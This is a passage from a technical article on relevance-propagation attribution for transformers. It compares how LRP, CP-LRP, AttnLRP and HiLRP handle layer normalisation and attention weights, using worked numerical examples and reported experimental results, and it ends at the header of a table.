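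*Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which recasts propagation rules as a two-player game, also freezes the mean, so each output depends only on the input at its own coordinate. According to the paper, DAVE, another 2026 method for vision transformers, also holds both statistics fixed. In the example, the first input receives a score of 3.674, three times the output, and a constant of −2.449 makes up the difference. The rule treats this constant as a bias-like term, although it comes from the mean, which the layer calculated from the three inputs. *Playing the Network Backward* cites Ali and colleagues for freezing the mean, but their rule does not do this.

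Achtibat and colleagues use an identity rule, which passes each coordinate's relevance through the division unchanged. They derive it from a Taylor expansion of $u_j/d(u)$ around the zero vector, where $d(u)$ is the divisor. At zero, the slope of output $j$ is $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ for its own coordinate and zero for every other, so all of the output's relevance goes to coordinate $j$. The expansion shows where the relevance should go, but it approximates the layer poorly. With $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, the slope at zero is 1,000, whereas the division multiplies a vector with variance 1 by only about 1. This difference doesn't show in the final scores because they are rescaled to conserve relevance.

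The identity rule covers only the division. Achtibat and colleagues apply the ε-rule to the mean subtraction, which is linear, so their full treatment of layer normalisation gives the frozen-divisor scores. The last column of the table shows the scores from applying the identity rule to the whole layer.

That shortcut can be numerically unstable. For the input $(0,2,1)$, the first output is −1.225, and the shortcut assigns all of it to the first coordinate, whose value is zero. If a weighted sum in an earlier layer produced that zero, the proportional rule then divides by zero, or by a tiny stabiliser. Achtibat and colleagues describe this instability for any function that can turn a zero input into a nonzero output.

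### Which repair to prefer

Let $g_i = \partial f/\partial y_i$ be the gradient just above the core layer, and $\bar g$ its average over the coordinates. The repairs then give coordinate $i$ these scores:

$$\underbrace{\frac{u_i(g_i-\bar g)}{\sigma}}_{\text{frozen divisor}}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{u_i\,g_i}{\sigma}}_{\text{frozen mean and divisor}}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{(u_i-\mu)\,g_i}{\sigma}}_{\text{identity}}$$

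The frozen-divisor and identity repairs give the token the same total score just below the layer but divide it differently among coordinates. This division affects scores further down because earlier layers produced those coordinates with different weights. Freezing the mean changes the token's total by $n\mu\bar g/\sigma$. If $\mu$ and $\bar g$ are both zero, all three repairs give the same scores.

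A good reason to prefer the frozen divisor is that its scores do not depend on whether the mean subtraction is a separate step. As Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), programmers can fold this subtraction into the neighbouring layers' weights, leaving only the division, without changing the function the network computes. Frozen-divisor scores at the earlier layer's inputs stay the same, because the gradient of a linear map does not depend on how many steps the map is written in. The rule that freezes the mean gives different scores after the rewriting, because there is no mean left to freeze and its scores become the frozen-divisor ones. Applying the identity rule to the whole layer has the same problem. Sundararajan and colleagues criticised LRP for this dependence on how layers are written.

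In RMSNorm, all three repairs become the same rule because there is no mean to subtract. For the input $(3,2,1)$, the root mean square is 2.160 and the first output is 1.389. Gradient × input gives scores of 0.496, −0.397 and −0.099 for that output. These again sum to zero, since RMSNorm's output also doesn't depend on the scale of its input. Freezing the divisor gives 1.389, 0 and 0.

Arras and colleagues compare three methods that divide up the logit: LRP, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit, which tracks contributions forwards. All three treat the standard deviation in layer normalisation as a constant. In the verb test on GPT-2 small, gradient × input did no better than random scores, while LRP ranked the subject among the top two tokens in 74% of sentences and AttnLRP in 71%. LRP and AttnLRP also change the rule for attention, so the gain can't be attributed to the normalisation rule alone.

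### One missed layer

The fix must be applied at every normalisation layer, and common tests may not reveal that one was missed. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) studies vision transformers that process an image in stages and reduce its resolution between them. AttnLRP has no rules for these reduction steps. If a user applies it anyway, the software uses ordinary gradients wherever a rule is missing, and the normalisation layers there cancel the total score.

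The table compares this naive extension with HiLRP on 100 images. The pointing score is the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the object. The relevance total is given as a fraction of the logit, so a value of 1 would mean exact conservation.

| Model | Naive AttnLRP: pointing score | Naive AttnLRP: relevance total | HiLRP: pointing score | HiLRP: relevance total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
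| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

On four of the five models, the naive scores sum to zero, yet the brightest pixel usually lies on the object. The pointing score depends only on that pixel's location, so it does not detect the zero sum. Faithfulness correlation, a common perturbation test, did not help either. Across 118 combinations of model and method, its average stayed between −0.072 and 0.085, while scores for individual images typically varied by 0.23. Nishankar and colleagues think these models are so robust to masking that hiding an important region barely changes the logit.

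Attribution software can miss a normalisation layer because of class inheritance. The software often replaces the forward computation of a general normalisation class with a version that has a frozen divisor. The image-model library timm defines subclasses with their own forward computation, so the replacement doesn't affect them and their layers run as before, without an error message. One such layer forces each token's relevance to sum to zero, which corrupts the scores in the deep stages of the network.

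HiLRP therefore replaces the computation in each specific class and adds an audit. The program aborts if any layer that normalises by its own input's statistics runs unmodified. It also records the ratio of total relevance to the logit at each stage, so a user can see where relevance disappears. This ratio takes almost no extra work to compute, and any method designed to conserve relevance could report it.

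Passing the audit rules out one specific fault but does not guarantee conservation at the pixels. On EfficientViT-B1, HiLRP's pixel scores sum to only 13% of the logit. Nishankar and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to the rule they use for convolutions and the first layer. To reduce noise, this rule gives extra weight to positive contributions.

They also tried freezing the mean in a MobileViT-v2 normalisation layer, which averages over the whole image and so makes every location depend on every other. Freezing it made localisation worse without improving conservation, and they dropped the idea. This is weak evidence against freezing means in general, because it comes from a single model and a layer that averages over far more than one token vector.

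The zero-sum proof applies to any function whose output stays the same when its input is rescaled. Cosine similarity, which divides the dot product of two vectors by their lengths, is a common example. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, uses it as its final score. HiLRP must treat the two lengths as constants to explain such a score.

### What a frozen divisor ignores

Freezing the divisor restores the total but does not account for how removing one contribution changes the divisor for all the others. In the example, the frozen-divisor rule gives the third input a score of −0.408, which implies that setting this input to zero would raise the first output by 0.408, since the mean falls. But the standard deviation also grows, from 0.816 to 1.247, and the output falls from 1.225 to 1.069. The leave-one-out effect is therefore +0.156, so the frozen score has the wrong sign.

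For the second input, the frozen score is −0.816 and the leave-one-out effect is −0.112. For the first input, both are 2.449, because removing it happens to leave the standard deviation unchanged.

The same effect occurs at a language model's final normalisation. Let $r$ be the residual stream there with its mean removed, $c$ the part that one attention head contributed, and $w$ the direction that the output matrix reads for a particular word. Removing $c$ changes the standard deviation from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$, and the logit changes by

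$$\frac{r\cdot w}{\sigma} - \frac{(r-c)\cdot w}{\sigma'} = \frac{c\cdot w}{\sigma} + (r-c)\cdot w\,\Big(\frac1\sigma-\frac1{\sigma'}\Big).$$

The first term on the right is the frozen-divisor score. The second is the head's effect on the other components' contributions, and it can be large even when the head adds nothing in the direction $w$. For example, if the other components contribute 20 before division and removing the head lowers the standard deviation from 2 to 1.9, the logit rises from 10 to 10.53. The head lowered the logit by about half a point, but its frozen-divisor score is zero.

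Baroni and colleagues measured the size of this error in GPT-2 small. For every attention head, they compared direct logit attribution, which uses the frozen divisor, with the direct effect, found by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputing the normalisation. They measured both on the logit of the correct next word, over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average error was 49% of the average direct effect, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

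They made the same comparison in a version of GPT-2 small without layer normalisation. They built it by replacing the divisor in one normalisation layer at a time with a fixed number, the average standard deviation over many tokens, and training the model a little between replacements. The frozen-divisor rule treats the divisor as constant, which it is in this model, so the two formulas are identical and the error was necessarily 0%. The error was 58% in a control model that had the same amount of extra training but kept its normalisation, so the training itself did not remove the error.

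The 49% figure covers only the last of 25 normalisation layers, so it doesn't give the error of scores that pass through all of them. Part of the disagreement is also unavoidable for complete scores, which must sum to the output. In the example with three inputs, the output is 1.225, but the leave-one-out effects are 2.449, −0.112 and 0.156, which sum to 2.494. Complete scores therefore can't match all three effects.

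An earlier paper, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), found the problem less serious. It compared scores that skip the final normalisation with direct effects that include it, for the most important neurons in one layer of GPT-2. The results differed only in magnitude, and the paper concludes that concerns about the simpler scores "are not dire". The two findings are compatible because an average error of 49% can come largely from wrong magnitudes, and the 2023 paper covered only one task. A frozen divisor may therefore be good enough to identify the important components but not to measure how much each contributes.

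Freezing the divisor fails completely for some components. "Confidence neurons" in the last feed-forward layer have large output weights but change all logits by about the same amount. An equal change to every logit leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged and cancels in the difference between two logits, so a frozen-divisor score for that difference is close to zero. These neurons act through the divisor by enlarging the residual stream, which shrinks the differences between logits and makes the model less certain.

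Baroni and colleagues replaced the activation of each of three such neurons in GPT-2 medium with its average value. The prediction error rose in the original model but did not change in the version without layer normalisation. That version's predictions were also less uncertain overall, with an average entropy of 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original.

Models without layer normalisation are simpler to explain but slightly less accurate. On the text used for the extra training, their prediction loss was 0.01 to 0.07 higher than that of the control models across the four GPT-2 sizes. But a fixed divisor removes a safeguard. On another collection of text, the largest model's median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, but a few unusual sequences raised its average loss to 130.

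These models also differ internally from the originals. In GPT-2 medium, the first token's vector normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but without normalisation it stays between about 300 and 500. A score that is exact for the modified model is therefore not necessarily exact for the original, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using one as a stand-in for the other.

Removing layer normalisation also did not make a related method, attribution patching, more accurate. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if a vector from one run of the model replaced the corresponding vector in another. Researchers had blamed layer normalisation for many of its errors, because the gradient along the residual stream vanishes there. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 small has to choose the right name to complete a sentence. Compared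 with the control model, the average improvement per layer without layer normalisation was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. They conclude that the errors probably come from the transformer's other nonlinear operations.

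## What happens if attention weights are treated as constants?

Freezing the divisor of layer normalisation stops relevance from vanishing there. Ali and colleagues handled attention the same way. The model computes its attention weights as usual, and the backward pass then treats them as constants. This restores the correct total. But unlike the divisor, attention weights determine which tokens the model reads from, and when they are frozen, no token receives credit for influencing that selection.

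### Where a head reads and what it copies

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe an attention head as two separable operations. In the notation used so far, the head adds the vector

$$h_t=\sum_s a_{ts}\,W_OW_V\,u_s$$

to the residual stream of token $t$. The query and key matrices affect only the weight $a_{ts}$, which determines how much the head reads from each source token $s$. The product $W_OW_V$ determines what the head takes from a source token and what it writes at the destination. Once the weights are fixed, the destination no longer matters: if two tokens attend equally to the same source token, they receive the same vector from it.

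This separation causes odd mistakes in small models. Suppose a head in a one-layer language model has learned to predict "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at". In both cases the head reads from "keep", so it writes the same information about the next word. It must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they read the weights of trained heads.

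"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" proposes a thought experiment in which a model runs twice. The first run records every attention weight, and the second uses the recorded weights instead of computing new ones. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens. This is true of the paper's simplified models, which have no feed-forward layers, biases or layer normalisation. In a complete transformer, freezing the attention weights makes only the attention steps linear, so activation functions and normalisation layers still need their own attribution rules.

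### Why the total is correct

For a linear step, LRP's proportional rule gives the same scores as gradient × input. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the explained output with respect to $h_t$. With frozen weights, source token $s$ receives

$$R_s=\sum_t a_{ts}\;g_t\cdot(W_OW_V\,u_s).$$

Summing over all source tokens gives $\sum_t g_t\cdot h_t$, which equals the relevance that arrived at the head's output. If the values include a bias, so that $v_s = W_Vu_s+b_V$, the head adds $W_Ob_V$ to every token regardless of where it attends, because each token's attention weights sum to 1. The corresponding part of the relevance, $g_t\cdot W_Ob_V$ for each token, belongs to the bias rather than to any input.

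Using several heads adds no further difficulty. Elhage and colleagues point out that we can split the output matrix into one block per head, so the attention layer's output is a sum of independent head outputs. The heads' attribution scores then add up as well.

For example, take two tokens with the values 2 and 1. The first head has weights 0.75 and 0.25 and doubles the weighted sum, so it outputs 3.5 and the tokens' scores are 3 and 0.5. The second head has equal weights and reverses the sign, so it outputs −1.5 and the scores are −1 and −0.5. The two outputs add up to 2, and the tokens' total scores are 2 and 0. The second token's total is zero because its effects through the two heads cancel, which is visible only in the scores for the separate heads.

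### What the ordinary gradient counts twice

Let the two tokens be the numbers 1 and 0, where each is its own key and value, and let the query be 1. Multiplying the query by each key gives match scores of 1 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.731 and 0.269, so the output is $0.731\cdot1+0.269\cdot0=0.731$. Treating the weights as constants gives the first token an attribution score of 0.731 and the second a score of 0, which sum to the output.

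Gradient × input also differentiates through the weights. Increasing the first token increases both its value and the attention it gets, so the slope has two terms:

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial u_1}=a_1+a_1(u_1-o)=0.731+0.731\cdot0.269=0.928.$$

The first token therefore gets 0.928, and the second still gets 0 because its value is zero. The total is 27% too high. If the query is also an input, as it is in a transformer, it gets 0.197 and the total rises to 1.124.

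Ali and colleagues derive the size of this error. Let $z_{ts}$ be the match score between tokens $t$ and $s$ before the softmax. Gradient × input then gives all the inputs of a head a total of

$$\sum_t R(o_t)\;+\;2\sum_t \mathrm{Cov}_t(z_{ts},v_s)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial o_t},$$

where the covariance treats the attention weights of token $t$ as probabilities. One copy of the covariance comes from the keys and the other from the query. In the example, the covariance is 0.197, and twice that is the difference between 0.731 and 1.124. Ali and colleagues state the result for centred inputs, but the longer formula in their appendix reduces to the same covariance without this assumption.

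The extra term is positive if a head attends most to tokens whose values raise the output, and negative if it attends most to tokens whose values lower it, so gradient × input overstates the contributions of some heads and understates those of others. This error is less severe than the one at layer normalisation, where almost none of the total remains, but it is less predictable.

*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) traces the problem to the product rule. If the scores for each of two factors are complete, counting any bias terms, then the scores obtained by differentiating their product sum to twice its value. This is why each factor in the earlier example $f=x_1x_2$ received the whole output as its score. Mehri and colleagues prove that freezing either factor makes the scores sum to the product's value again, provided the other factor's scores are complete.

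This condition gives a reason to freeze the weights rather than the values. The values are linear in the tokens, so their scores are complete, while the weights come from a softmax, whose scores are incomplete. If we freeze the values in the two-token example and let relevance pass only through the weights, the first token and the query each get 0.197. The unrounded scores sum to 0.393, but the output is 0.731.

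### CP-LRP and its experiments

Ali and colleagues made frozen weights standard for LRP in transformers. Later papers call their method CP-LRP, after the "conservative propagation" in their paper's title. For attention, the `detach()` call changes one expression. If `A` holds the attention weights and `V` the values, `A @ V` becomes `A.detach() @ V`. Tokens then receive relevance only for the values they supply, not for their role as queries or keys.

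The idea came from recurrent networks. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, multiply each signal by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the signal passes. An LRP rule from 2017 gave all the relevance of the product to the signal and none to the gate. Arras and colleagues note that freezing the attention weights is the same "signal-take-all" rule, with the attention weight as the gate.

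Ali and colleagues tested CP-LRP on nine datasets. Seven contained text (two of film reviews, three of tweets and two of dialogue). The other two contained graphs, one made from images of handwritten digits and one from 1,522 molecules classified by whether they inhibit a certain enzyme. In the main test, they replaced every word of a text with an "unknown" token and then restored the words, starting with the highest-scoring. They recorded the probability of the correct class as words were restored and reported the area under this curve. For graphs, they added nodes to an empty graph.

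The table shows five of the datasets and the average over all nine. Generic Attention Explainability, the best attention-based baseline on average, combines attention weights with gradients.

| Method | IMDB reviews | SST-2 reviews | Tweet emotions | Molecules | Digits | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.516 | 0.624 | 0.324 | 0.535 |
| Attention rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.554 | 0.653 | 0.358 | 0.569 |
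| Generic Attention Explainability | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.426 | 0.658 |
| Gradient × input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.646 | 0.942 | 0.728 |
| Frozen attention weights only | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.645 | 0.942 | 0.737 |
| Frozen normalisation divisor only | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.702 | 0.947 | 0.777 |
| Both (CP-LRP) | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.707 | 0.948 | 0.783 |

CP-LRP has the highest score on every dataset, but most of the gain comes from its normalisation rule, which freezes the divisor in layer normalisation. Freezing only the attention weights raises the average score by 0.009 and slightly lowers the score on IMDB and the molecule data. Freezing only the divisor raises the average by 0.049, and freezing the attention weights as well adds another 0.006.

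A second test removed words or nodes in order of increasing absolute score and measured how much the output changed. Freezing the attention weights alone made the result worse on three of the nine datasets. Adding frozen weights to the frozen divisor improved it on all nine, as in the first test. So the attention rule seems to help, but only a little, and these experiments are not strong evidence that attention weights in particular should be frozen.

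Ali and colleagues also checked conservation directly by plotting the sum of the scores against the output. The sums from CP-LRP stayed close to the diagonal on film reviews and digits, with small deviations that they put down to biases. On digits, the sums from gradient × input were almost anticorrelated with the output. Yet in the table, gradient × input does nearly as well on digits as CP-LRP (0.942 against 0.948). The test uses only the order of the scores, so it does not detect the wrong totals.

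Ali and colleagues end the paper by using CP-LRP to measure how personal names in film reviews affect the sentiment predictions of DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. The names that pushed predictions most strongly towards positive were mostly common Western male ones, such as "lee" and "barry", while "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" were among the most negative. Because CP-LRP treats attention weights as constants, these scores leave out any effect a name has by changing how much attention the model gives to other words.

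CP-LRP does less well on images. Mehri and colleagues tested it on the vision transformer ViT-B, with 1,000 images from each of four datasets. They hid the highest-scoring parts of each image first and measured how quickly the model's predictions changed, where higher is better. CP-LRP averaged 33.9, below gradient × input at 37.0 and not far above random scores at 26.9. The gap was widest on X-ray images, at 19.2 against 25.5.

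Their own method, LibraGrad, also freezes the attention weights and the divisor, along with part of the activation function. Applied to gradient × input, it averaged 38.1, compared with 33.9 for CP-LRP. Both methods treat attention alike, so the attention rule can't account for the difference. The activation function may explain it, because according to Arras and colleagues, early implementations of CP-LRP had no LRP rule for that function.

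LibraGrad also raised the average scores of seven other gradient-based methods. FullGrad+, which adds up the scores from every layer, including those of the biases, rose from 48.1 to 62.8. But Mehri and colleagues changed attention, normalisation and activations together, so we can't tell from these gains how much freezing the attention weights contributed.

### What frozen weights leave out

Frozen weights can give a token no credit even when it largely determines the output. Suppose token A has a value of 1 and a match score of 0, while token B has a value of 0 and a match score of 2. The softmax gives A a weight of 0.119 and B a weight of 0.881, so the output is 0.119. With frozen weights, A receives all the credit for this output because B's value is zero.

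B is the reason the output is so low. If we lower its match score to 0, the two weights become equal and the output rises to 0.5. If we remove B from the softmax, A gets all the attention and the output rises to 1. The leave-one-out effects are therefore 0.119 for A and −0.881 for B. The frozen scores are 0.119 for A and 0 for B, so ranking by them puts B last even though it has by far the larger effect.

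| | Token A | Token B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 0.119 | 0 | 0.119 |
| Gradient × input, through values and match scores | 0.119 | −0.210 | −0.091 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.119 | −0.881 | −0.762 |

The ordinary gradient gives B a score of −0.210, which correctly reflects that B lowers the output but makes the total negative when the output is positive. The frozen scores have the right total but don't reflect B's negative effect. To get both right, a method must give relevance to the match scores while keeping the total correct.

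Treating attention weights as constants leaves out more as depth increases, because a head in a later layer can use the output of earlier heads in two ways. It can pass that output on through its values, or use it in its queries and keys to determine where it attends. With the weights held constant, attribution scores propagate only through the values.

Elhage and colleagues studied two-layer, attention-only models, in which a second-layer head can use the first layer's output through its values or through its queries and keys. Chains in which one head passes on what another moved played no significant role. In their view, the second layer's main new ability was that its queries and keys could depend on the first layer. Treating attention weights as constants therefore removes most of what the second layer adds in these models, where researchers understand the mechanism best. The models are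 tiny, though, and the balance may well be different in large ones.

### When the narrower question is the right one

The usual defence is that attribution with frozen weights answers a narrower question, namely which tokens supplied the content that produced the output, given how much each head attended to each token. *Playing the Network Backward*, which also passes relevance through the values only, describes its scores as explaining the network "conditioned on its realized attention pattern". In the example of A and B, A alone supplied the content, so B's score of zero is correct. The score is misleading only if a reader takes it to mean that B had no influence.

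*Playing the Network Backward* also reports an experiment that supports this choice. On ViT-B/16, replacing its value-path rule with the full gradient through the attention block lowered the localisation score from 0.711 to 0.624. But the full gradient brings back the covariance error, so the drop may come from the incorrect totals rather than from giving credit to queries and keys. The researchers had also chosen the other settings to maximise this score with the value-path rule in place. The result is stronger evidence against using the plain gradient than for ignoring the match scores.

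The narrower question suits heads that copy. Elhage and colleagues estimate that 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models mainly copy tokens. They describe one pattern with names that the model sometimes splits in two. After the fragment "R", a head attends to an earlier whole word that could complete it, such as "Ralph", and predicts "alph". If we want to know where "alph" came from, "Ralph" is the right answer, and frozen weights give "Ralph" all the credit that passes through this head.

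An explanation of why the model predicted "alph" at this point has to include "R", because a different fragment would have made the head attend to a different word. With frozen weights, "R" gets no credit for determining where the head attends, though it can still receive credit through other routes, such as the residual connection. Similarly, when a model answers questions about a passage, frozen weights may lead to high scores for the sentence that contains the answer and low scores for the question, even though another question would have produced another answer.

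Scores computed with frozen attention weights are therefore a reasonable choice for finding the source of copied or combined content and for studying a model's parts one at a time, which is why work on tracing circuits inside language models also uses them. They are a poor choice for predicting what happens if a word is deleted or changed, because the model will then recompute its attention weights. Most perturbation tests delete or change words, so they evaluate CP-LRP on a task it was not designed for.

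Researchers have not agreed on a replacement for CP-LRP, which is still in use. Achtibat and colleagues say it improves considerably on earlier LRP variants but object that it stops relevance at the softmax. Their AttnLRP passes part of that relevance on to the queries and keys. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that CP-LRP's scores agree with leave-one-out better than AttnLRP's do on short film reviews. Nishankar and colleagues made CP-LRP the default in HiLRP in 2026 because it preserves more of the total relevance.

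## Should scores also pass to queries and keys?

CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants, so token B in the earlier example got a score of 0, although removing it would have raised the output from 0.119 to 1. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, passes part of the relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys, so tokens like B can receive a score. It does better than CP-LRP in many tests and worse in others, and researchers still disagree about which to use.

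### How AttnLRP divides relevance

Relevance reaches an attention head at the weighted sum $o_t=\sum_s a_{ts}v_s$. AttnLRP divides it among the terms of this sum with the proportional rule. Each term is an attention weight times a value component, and each factor gets half of the term's relevance. If component $p$ of $o_t$ has relevance $R_{tp}$, the factors receive

$$R(a_{ts})=\sum_p \frac{a_{ts}v_{sp}}{2\,o_{tp}}R_{tp},\qquad R(v_{sp})=\sum_t \frac{a_{ts}v_{sp}}{2\,o_{tp}}R_{tp},$$

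with a small stabiliser in the denominators.

Achtibat and colleagues derive the equal split in two ways. The first uses Shapley values with zero as the reference. The product stays at zero until both factors are switched on, so the factor switched on second is assigned the whole product. Averaged over the two orders, each factor receives half. The second is a Taylor expansion at the actual input. For $x_1x_2$ at $(2,3)$, slope times value gives each factor 6, and the constant term of the expansion is −6. Splitting this constant equally adds −3 to each factor, which leaves each with 3.

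The attention weights now hold half of the relevance, which has to pass through the softmax. For one query, the slope of weight $a_j$ with respect to match score $z_i$ is $a_j(\delta_{ij}-a_i)$. Multiplying by $z_i$ and by $R(a_j)/a_j$, and summing over $j$, gives the AttnLRP rule

$$R(z_i)=z_i\Big(R(a_i)-a_i\sum_j R(a_j)\Big).$$

This is gradient × input applied only to the softmax. A positive match score receives positive relevance if its weight has more than a proportional share of the total.

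The expansion also has a constant term, which absorbs $R(a_j)\,(1-z_j+\bar z)$ of the relevance of each weight $a_j$, where $\bar z=\sum_i a_iz_i$ is the average match score. Achtibat and colleagues treat this term like a bias and do not pass its share on, because softmax outputs are nonzero even when every input is zero. Spreading that share over the match scores would restore the total relevance, but can cause the numerical instability described earlier.

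Each match score is a product of a query and a key, so AttnLRP splits its relevance equally once more.

In the earlier example with two tokens, the values and the match scores were both 1 and 0, and the output was 0.731. The first token's term holds all the relevance, so its value and its attention weight get 0.366 each. The softmax rule passes $0.366-0.731\cdot0.366=0.098$ to the first match score and nothing to the second. The constant term absorbs the other 0.267. The key and query then get 0.049 each. Together with the value's 0.366, about 63% of the output reaches the inputs.

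AttnLRP gives token A a score of 0.060 and token B a score of −0.105. B's score now has the right sign and is larger than A's in absolute value. But the two scores sum to −0.045, while the output is positive. The constant term absorbs 0.165, more than the 0.060 that entered the softmax.

These scores are exactly half of what gradient × input gave A and B. Arras and colleagues show that this holds for any product and use it to simplify the code. They replace each product $ab$ with $\tfrac12ab$ plus another $\tfrac12ab$ that automatic differentiation treats as a constant. This halves the gradients without changing the output, so ordinary gradient × input returns the AttnLRP shares. Their version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

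Because of the halving, a route through the values of one attention layer counts half as much under AttnLRP as under CP-LRP, while the residual connection around that layer keeps its full weight. A route through the values of five attention layers counts 1/32 as much. Routes through queries or keys count a quarter as much per layer as they do in the ordinary gradient. Unlike CP-LRP, AttnLRP therefore shifts credit towards routes that cross few attention layers.

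### The first tests

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on models current in 2024. The first three rows of the table show the area between the two perturbation curves (higher is better). The last two rows show the share of correctly answered questions for which the highest-scoring token lay inside the answer.

| Model and data | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet photographs | 2.53 | 6.19 | 4.71 |
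| LLaMa 2 7B, film reviews | 1.72 | 2.50 | 1.61 |
| LLaMa 2 7B, next word on Wikipedia | 7.85 | 10.93 | 9.79 |
| Mixtral 8x7b, questions about a text | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Flan-T5-XL, questions about a text | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The large gap on the vision transformer comes mostly from the γ-rule, which AttnLRP used in that model's linear layers. This rule multiplies positive weights by $1+\gamma$ before dividing relevance proportionally, which reduces noise. With the same γ-rule, CP-LRP scored 6.06, so AttnLRP's new attention rules added only 0.13.

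Mixtral differs from the other models in its feed-forward networks as well as its attention. It has several of these networks, called experts, and a router that uses a softmax to choose and weight a few of them for each token. AttnLRP passes relevance through that softmax too. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the gap on Mixtral to these extra nonlinear steps. The gap almost disappears on Flan-T5, which has only standard attention layers. The two LLaMa 2 rows are better evidence for passing scores to queries and keys, although LLaMa's feed-forward layers also multiply two input-dependent factors.

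AttnLRP did not perform best on every measure. AtMan, which suppresses tokens inside the attention layers and measures the effect, matched the full extent of the answer better on Mixtral. Its positive scores had an overlap of 0.83 with the answer, against 0.72 for AttnLRP.

In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) still use the method for models that answer questions about images or sound. They found that text tokens receive most of the relevance, and that this imbalance tends to be strongest when the model is wrong. Before the model generates each new word, they adjust its keys and values to increase the relevance of the image or sound tokens, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much.

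On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this raised accuracy on yes/no questions about which objects a picture contains from 79.8% to 87.9%. In image captions, the share of sentences that mention an object not in the picture fell from 52% to 42.7%, though the captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the real objects. AttnLRP scores evidently carry useful information about what these models rely on. The experiments used only AttnLRP, so CP-LRP might have worked as well.

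### Two networks that compute the same function

In October 2025, You and colleagues proved that AttnLRP's equal split violates implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function receive the same scores.

Their proof uses the product $f=x_1x_2x_3$ at $(2,3,4)$, where the output is 24. A network can compute it as $(x_1x_2)x_3$ or as $x_1(x_2x_3)$. In the first network, the rule gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the intermediate result $x_1x_2$, then splits the latter equally, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ get 6 each. In the second network, $x_1$ gets 12, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ get 6 each.

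| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either network | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The two networks have identical outputs and gradients, so the difference comes only from the order of multiplication. Achtibat and colleagues derived their rule for any number of factors, and applying it to all three at once would give each input a score of 8. The problem arises when software applies the rule to two factors at a time.

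CP-LRP avoids this inconsistency by choosing one factor in advance. If we freeze $x_1$ and $x_2$ and follow only $x_3$, then $x_3$ gets 24 in both networks. But this requires a good reason to follow $x_3$ rather than $x_1$.

You et al. then looked for the same effect in a trained model. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so its output is a product of three matrices, $QK^\top V$, which hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens. A program can compute either $QK^\top$ or $K^\top V$ first. They built both versions with the same weights and trained them to recognise handwritten digits of 14 by 14 pixels, reaching 85% accuracy.

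AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, whereas integrated gradients gave both versions identical scores. AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out was close to zero in both versions (0.07 and −0.07), and integrated gradients did worse, at −0.37. Implementation invariance therefore does not guarantee agreement with leave-one-out.

In standard attention, the softmax comes between the two matrix products, so a program cannot regroup them in this way. You et al. suggest only that other rewritings may cause similar problems. For example, optimised attention code often adds up the values weighted by the unnormalised exponentials, then divides by the sum of the exponentials. Applying the equal split to each of those steps would give the values a quarter of the relevance instead of half. AttnLRP avoids this if the software treats the whole softmax as one operation.

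### Agreement with leave-one-out

You et al. also object to the softmax rule. When all match scores are near zero, the model spreads its attention evenly by default, and they argue that LRP then assigns relevance for this default behaviour. The rule also relies on slopes at the current match scores, and these slopes may not predict what happens when a token is removed.

This linear approximation can make scores too small or too large. Suppose the values are again 1 and 0 and the match scores are 10 and 0. The first token gets almost all the attention, and the output is close to 1. The softmax is nearly flat there, so the rule gives the first match score only 0.0002, although setting that score to zero would halve the output. If both match scores are 10, the output is 0.5 and the rule gives them 1.25 and −1.25, although setting either to zero would change the output by only about 0.5.

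To measure the effect in real models, You and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of BERT-base to classify film reviews, one on single sentences from SST and the other on long reviews from IMDB. They masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the logit, and correlated these changes with each method's scores. They also measured the area between the two perturbation curves.

| Scores | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: area between curves | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: area between curves |
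|---|---|---|---|---|
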